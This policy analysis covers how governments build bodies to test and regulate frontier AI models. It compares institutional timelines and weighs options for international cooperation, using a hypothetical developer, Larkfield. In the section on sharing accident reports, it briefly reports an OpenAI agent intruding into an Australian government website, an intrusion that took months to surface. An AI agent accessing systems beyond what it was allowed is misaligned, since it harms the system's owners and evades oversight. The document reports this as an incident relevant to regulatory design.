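Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders include the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. The force has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the proper role of the federal government.

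The Force cannot override a state law. Its charter directs it to look for ways to strengthen incident response under existing legal authority, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as cited in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The charter also calls for preventing overregulation, Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports. On 9 October the Force declared that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but it isn't clear which law would let it punish a developer that refused. The Force could still affect the states if its report recommends that Congress override their laws or that federal agencies take over incident reporting.

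### Sharing the work between countries

Governments that may not get access to models on their own could pool their testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links the EU's AI Office with public institutes in countries including Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise tested AI agents for fraud, cyber abilities and leaks of sensitive information. Such exercises help institutes agree on methods, but the first did not show that members would share access to a secret model, because Llama's weights were already public.

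The members could go further and accept one another's results. If ten governments each spent six weeks testing L5, they would use 60 team-weeks. If two did the full test and the other eight each spent a week checking their work, the total would fall to 20. Fewer bodies would also hold Larkfield's files. If each body had a 1% chance of a leak every year, ten bodies would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one leak a year, and two would have about 2%. But if both testers missed the same danger, all ten governments would miss it.

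Drug regulators in the EU and the United States have done something similar. Under a 2017 agreement, they rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. They began doing so only after each side had assessed the other's inspectors. AI institutes could begin the same way, by sending staff to watch each other's tests and read the transcripts.

National secrecy would limit this. Suppose the American testing center used classified knowledge of weapons to show that L5 could help make a pathogen. It might tell the AI Office the conclusion but not the test questions or L5's answers. The AI Office could not defend a ban in court with so little evidence, but the warning would give it good reason to run its own test.

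The other difficulty is unequal access. AISI was the only foreign government body given Mythos at the time, so other members of the network had to rely on what AISI published. Larkfield would resist giving an unreleased model to ten institutes and would probably choose the two or three it trusted most. Kenya would then have to accept tests it had not helped design, perhaps with no questions in Swahili.

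#### An agency on nuclear lines

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency. It would grow out of the network of institutes, starting with joint evaluations and later adding common safeguards, checks that countries followed them, and trial inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also help members benefit from the technology. A Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency with a registry of advanced chips and random audits to trace them. Countries whose rules the agency had not certified could not import the best chips.

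The nuclear comparison also shows the weakness of this plan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear-armed states it recognises to open all their facilities to the IAEA. An AI agency that made the same exception for the United States and China would miss nearly every frontier developer. The threat to withhold chips might persuade a country that imports them to join, but the United States designs most of the best chips and China is developing its own. Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", so the United States seems unlikely to join while he is in office.

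Sharing accident reports would demand less of governments. The World Internet Conference recommends coordinated incident reporting, and found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it studied had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. An OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government website took months to come to light, according to Neal Swaelens of the security company Manifold Security. If Larkfield had to report such an intrusion to one government within 72 hours, and that government had to warn the others within a day, Australia could search its systems for the agent that week.

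#### How to tell whether cooperation works

Joint statements and guidance are weak evidence of cooperation, because governments can sign them without giving anything up. A public list of the models each institute received, and when, would be better evidence, but Britain does not publish one. In January Narayan declined to say which companies had given AISI their latest models before release, saying the government gives no "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

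Institutes could also test the same closed model without seeing each other's results, then publish how far they agreed. If they agreed closely on several models, other governments would have good reason to rely on their results. It would be more impressive if a developer delayed a launch in its home country because a foreign institute had found a flaw. The hardest test would be a dispute between governments. If the United States and Britain fell out over trade and AISI still received the next American model before its release, Britain could start to treat its access as dependable.

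## How long such bodies take to build

A government that doesn't want to depend on another country's tests has to build its own institution, and developers will keep releasing models while it does. Britain had a team testing unreleased models within a year. The European Commission took three years to issue its first fine under its law on online platforms.

### From mandate to a sanction that survives in court

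Building a body that can both test models and punish developers takes about nine stages. The body first needs a mandate, money, a leader, core staff, secure facilities, tested methods and procedural rules. Then it can send its first compulsory request and, much later, impose a sanction that a court upholds.

Several steps in building such a body can happen at once. Engineers can build a secure network while the director is hiring, and lawyers can draft procedural rules before anyone has tested a model. Staff must be hired before testing methods can be developed, because somebody has to write the tasks and find out why they fail. Sanctions come last, because the regulator needs a duty that already applies, evidence of a breach, and time for the developer to reply and appeal. The longest delays usually come from hiring, from start dates written into the law, and from gathering evidence that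 will stand up in court.

The EU's AI Office could demand access to Larkfield's model, L5, before it had a secure place of its own to run it. The European Commission set up the office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025), and the office began work that June. Its safety unit had no permanent head until January 2026. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, Transformer reports, but the Commission took about 20 months to announce that Alessandro Abate of Oxford had the job. In September 2026, after the office had sent its first formal requests, the Commission was still building secure environments in which to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

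Some of the bodies around the office are even newer. The Act's Advisory Forum, which represents business and civil society, adopted its rules of procedure only in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Six timelines

The table shows months from each body's formal mandate. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on large online platforms. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. The PCAOB inspects American audit firms, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises American lenders.

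| | Mandate | First substantial work | First compulsory request or inspection | First penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Taskforce announced, March 2023 | Testing before release, by February 2024 (11 months) | No such power | No such power |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, January 2024 | Code of practice for models, July 2025 (18) | August 2026 (31) | None by early December 2026 (34 so far) |
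| Commission, under the DSA | Law in force, November 2022 | First large platforms designated, April 2023 (5) | October 2023 (11) | December 2025 (37) |
| Ofcom, under the Online Safety Act | Royal Assent, October 2023 | First codes of practice, December 2024 (14) | By April 2025 (18) | October 2025 (24) |
| PCAOB | Law signed, July 2002 | Declared ready to operate, April 2003 (9) | Mid-2003 (about 12) | May 2005 (34) |
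| CFPB | Law signed, July 2010 | Took over other agencies' powers, July 2011 (12) | July 2011 (12) | July 2012 (24) |

#### Why AISI was quick

The UK government did not need a new law to create AISI. Ministers announced its predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in March 2023 and gave it £100 million the next month, according to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Ian Hogarth became chair in June and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. At that point the technology secretary's department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had paused his PhD to join.

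Eleven weeks later, Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier. Hogarth's *Second progress report* (2023) put the total at 150 years by the end of October. It then grew more slowly, to 168 years in January. Headcount is a more useful measure than these flattering totals, in which one veteran counts for as much as several young engineers. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported 23 technical researchers in February and said that testing before release had begun. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), by May the institute had more than 30 and had published its first results, on models already available to the public.

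The taskforce had a fixed deadline because Britain was hosting a summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November 2023. It also had the backing of the prime minister, who had already secured promises of "deep model access" from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Downing Street's data science team helped with computing. The taskforce still had to follow the usual rules on spending and conflicts of interest, so political priority explains its speed better than exemption from Treasury controls does.

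A loose mandate also helped. In April 2023 ministers intended the money to build national AI capability and fund pilot projects in public services, but by September the taskforce was mainly evaluating risks. If Parliament had written the original purpose into an Act, ministers would probably have needed another Act to change it.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) has never reached the last two stages. In November 2024 it reported that it had evaluated 16 models in its first year and that the government planned to establish it in law. Two years later, Parliament has not passed such a law.

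#### Why the AI Office was slow

The AI Act postponed the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models until August 2026, so even a fully staffed office could not have sent a compulsory request in 2025. The office sent its first compulsory requests three weeks after the powers began, so slow hiring probably limited what it could ask and check more than it delayed the requests.

The Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software used in hiring, were also delayed. They were due to apply in August 2026, but legislators postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Christoph says the Commission had tied the delay to the readiness of technical standards and of bodies that could check compliance. Developers of general-purpose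 models could use the voluntary code of practice in the meantime, which helps to explain why the rules for those models stayed on schedule.

The next stages may be slower. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another before it imposes a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents, Uuk reports. Three campaign groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to go beyond requests and use evaluations, fines and market bans where needed. They also want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about their computing use and test results.

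The DSA gives some idea of how long that could take. Christoph notes that its enforcers had years of experience with competition law and a larger staff than the AI Office. They sent X, the social network, a formal request within two months of the DSA's main duties taking effect. The €120 million fine came 26 months later, although it concerned fairly simple breaches. These included a misleading "verified" badge and an unreliable database of advertisements (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). If the AI Office took as long, it would issue its first fine in about October 2028.

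The process also continues after a fine. X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the badge and 90 to remedy the other breaches, according to IRIS Merlin's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X also challenged the fine in court, and there appears to be no judgment yet.

#### Regulators with a head start

Ofcom already existed, and had roughly 350 people working on online safety around when Parliament passed the Online Safety Act. It still needed 14 months to publish its first codes, because the Act required it to consult widely before any duty could take effect. Ofcom imposed its first fine under the Act, of £20,000, on the American message board 4chan for not answering requests for information, and 4chan said it would not pay.

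The PCAOB had to start from nothing. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission 270 days to declare it ready, and the commission did so a day early, even though the board's first chairman had resigned within weeks of his appointment. The board could pay its members more than $400,000 a year because it is a nonprofit outside the civil service.

The CFPB took over staff, rules and powers from seven existing agencies and gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than an annual vote in Congress. It could examine large banks a year after President Obama signed the law, but it could not supervise most other lenders until it had a director, whom Obama appointed in January 2012 during what he treated as a Senate recess.

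The first penalties in these cases were relatively easy to impose. The CFPB's first was a settlement with Capital One over misleading sales of credit card extras. The PCAOB's first was against a small firm whose partners had hidden information from inspectors. The AI Office might similarly fine Larkfield for ignoring a letter years before it could win a case over whether L5 was dangerous.

#### Bodies that nobody finished

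This sample of six includes only bodies that got far enough to have a timeline. It leaves out failures such as the new audit regulator with stronger powers that the British government promised in 2019 and has not created. Including such failures would make construction look slower and less certain. Success can also be temporary. The Trump administration tried to shut down most of the CFPB in 2025, and CAISSI stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026.

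The choice of starting date matters just as much. The British government published its plans for online safety in April 2019, 78 months before Ofcom's first fine. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 40 months before it entered into force. Crises shorten the time it takes to pass a law. Congress passed the one that created the PCAOB within eight months of Enron's bankruptcy. A serious AI accident might have a similar effect, but legislators would then be writing the rules in a hurry.

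### What happens to AI in 24 months

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began 24 months later. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it doubles six times in that period and grows 64-fold. If it doubles every seven months, it grows about 11-fold:

2^(24/4) = 64 and 2^(24/7) ≈ 11

The evidence for the slower rate covers more years. METR's measurements since 2019, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), give a doubling time of about 196 days, or six and a half months. The faster rate fits recent models better. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In METR's January figures, the time horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, or roughly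 one doubling every 3.7 months. METR later corrected its method, which cut recent values by up to a fifth. If the correction cut only the Opus 4.5 value, by a fifth, the doubling time would be 4.3 months.

Nobody can say with much confidence whether the faster rate continued through 2026, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable and the leading models have reached that range.

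Task length also doesn't measure risk. METR's tasks come mainly from software work, and a model that can complete a week's worth of programming might be no help with virology. A model with a short time horizon could still be dangerous, because explaining one crucial step in making a pathogen might take an expert five minutes. The danger also depends on who can use the model and how well its safeguards work. So an 11-fold or 64-fold increase in task length doesn't mean risk grew by the same factor.

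The increase shows how quickly tests can go out of date. Suppose an institute begins with tasks that take a specialist one hour. After 24 months at the faster rate, it would need 64-hour tasks to find the limits of the best model. If three specialists attempted each of 20 such tasks, they would need 3,840 hours in total, about two years of full-time work for one person. At the slower rate, the total would be about 650 hours.

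Other parts of an institution stay useful much longer. An isolated network, a log of who opened which file and a procedure for hearing Larkfield's objections would be nearly as useful for L9 as for L5. A government can build these early without knowing what the next models will be able to do, but it should expect to replace the tests repeatedly.

### Ways to build faster

Exceptional hiring rules like AISI's help most in building a testing team. Even so, Hogarth's team found that persuading leading researchers to join government was its hardest task, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. Few people have the necessary skills, so higher pay at one institute may draw staff away from another. If AISI hires an evaluator from the AI Office, Britain builds its team faster but the EU is delayed.

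A government can avoid recruitment by transferring a whole team, as Congress did for the CFPB. Competition lawyers, investigators and security staff could move to an AI regulator within weeks and apply most of what they know. But few governments have an experienced team of frontier evaluators to transfer.

Outside partners can fill that gap for a while. Within 11 weeks, Hogarth's taskforce had agreed to work with ARC Evals (later METR) and the security firm Trail of Bits. The founders of another partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, joined on secondment, and Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford. By February 2024 the institute had more than 20 partner organisations. They gave it tests before it had enough staff to write them all, but some also worked for developers. ARC Evals, for example, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. If an institute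 relies on partners for long, they may understand its tests when its own staff do not.

Enforcement can start sooner if a regulator borrows powers from an older law. In January 2026, seven months before its AI Act powers began, the Commission opened an investigation into X under the DSA over sexual images made with its Grok tool, Help Net Security reports. Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched, and the service was unavailable in Italy for about a month. But an old law covers only the harms its drafters had in mind. Privacy law might give officials grounds to ask whether L5's training data contained medical records, but not how much virology material its filter had missed.

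A new regulator can start work sooner by adopting existing procedures and standards until it writes its own. The PCAOB had no auditing standards of its own in April 2003, so it adopted the accounting profession's existing ones as temporary rules and could start inspecting within months. An AI regulator could likewise begin with the EU's code of practice or AISI's published test methods.

### The case against haste

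The PCAOB adopted temporary standards written by the accounting profession, which it was supposed to supervise, and replaced a central group of them only in 2024, 21 years later. Once firms had trained their staff and built their software around the old standards, changing them was expensive, and other work always seemed more urgent.

Rushed AI tests could do more harm. Within about a year, AI models went from solving none of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles to solving most of them. If a government had banned the release of any model that could solve such a puzzle in 2024, the ban would probably have blocked leading models by 2026, whether or not they could attack a real network. Legislators would have had to repeal the ban or face challenges from companies. A rushed test could also approve a dangerous model, and the developer would then cite the government's approval.

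Courts may overturn a regulator's decision years later because its methods were weak. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009, and the EU's General Court annulled the fine in 2022, partly because of flaws in the economic analysis. The Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024. The Commission had not rushed the case, so a young office with new methods could easily do worse.

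These are good reasons not to write particular tests into a statute, but weaker reasons to delay everything else. A legislature can settle the right of access, the duty of secrecy and the procedure for appeals without knowing how to measure a model's biology skills. It can leave the tests to guidance that expires after a year unless the regulator renews it. Larkfield would then be less certain which tests L5 must pass. The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by judging each model under the guidance in force when the developer gave notice of it, unless a new danger had appeared since.

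### How long to allow

The ranges below are estimates and exclude the time a legislature needs to pass a law. The favourable column assumes strong political backing, flexible hiring and cooperative developers.

| | Clock starts | Favourable conditions | Ordinary conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing team that can evaluate an unreleased model | Money and a leader in place | 9 to 18 months | 2 to 3 years |
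| Secure custodian of training information | Money and a leader in place | 12 to 18 months | 18 to 30 months |
| Enforcer that has issued its first penalty | Law in force | 2 years | 3 to 4 years |
| Enforcer whose penalty has survived an appeal | Law in force | 4 years | 5 to 8 years |

The range for a testing team is based largely on AISI, which started testing unreleased models about eight months after Hogarth arrived. AISI had help from outside partners and advantages that few governments could copy. A team that only tested models already on the market, using existing software such as Inspect, might be ready in six months.

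The estimate for a custodian is the least certain, because no public body has yet shown that it can hold several developers' full training information safely. A custodian would need time to build an isolated system, vet staff, agree rules on access and deletion, and let outside attackers try to break in. A regulator that read the files at Larkfield's offices and kept only hashes of them could probably start within six to nine months.

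The bodies in the table took between 24 and 37 months to issue their first penalties, which supports the estimate for an enforcer fairly well. The length of appeals is harder to predict. The Supreme Court ruled on the PCAOB's constitutionality in 2010, eight years after the PCAOB was created, and in 2024 it was still deciding whether the CFPB's funding was lawful. Both bodies kept working in the meantime, so an AI regulator need not wait for a final judgment before it sends requests or tests models.

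The order of work affects the total time more than any single shortcut. The AI Act took 40 months from proposal to entry into force. A government that used that time to build a testing team and a secure system could have both in use before its law took effect, even under ordinary conditions. One that began hiring only after the law took effect might need another two or three years before it could check a developer's answers with its own tests.
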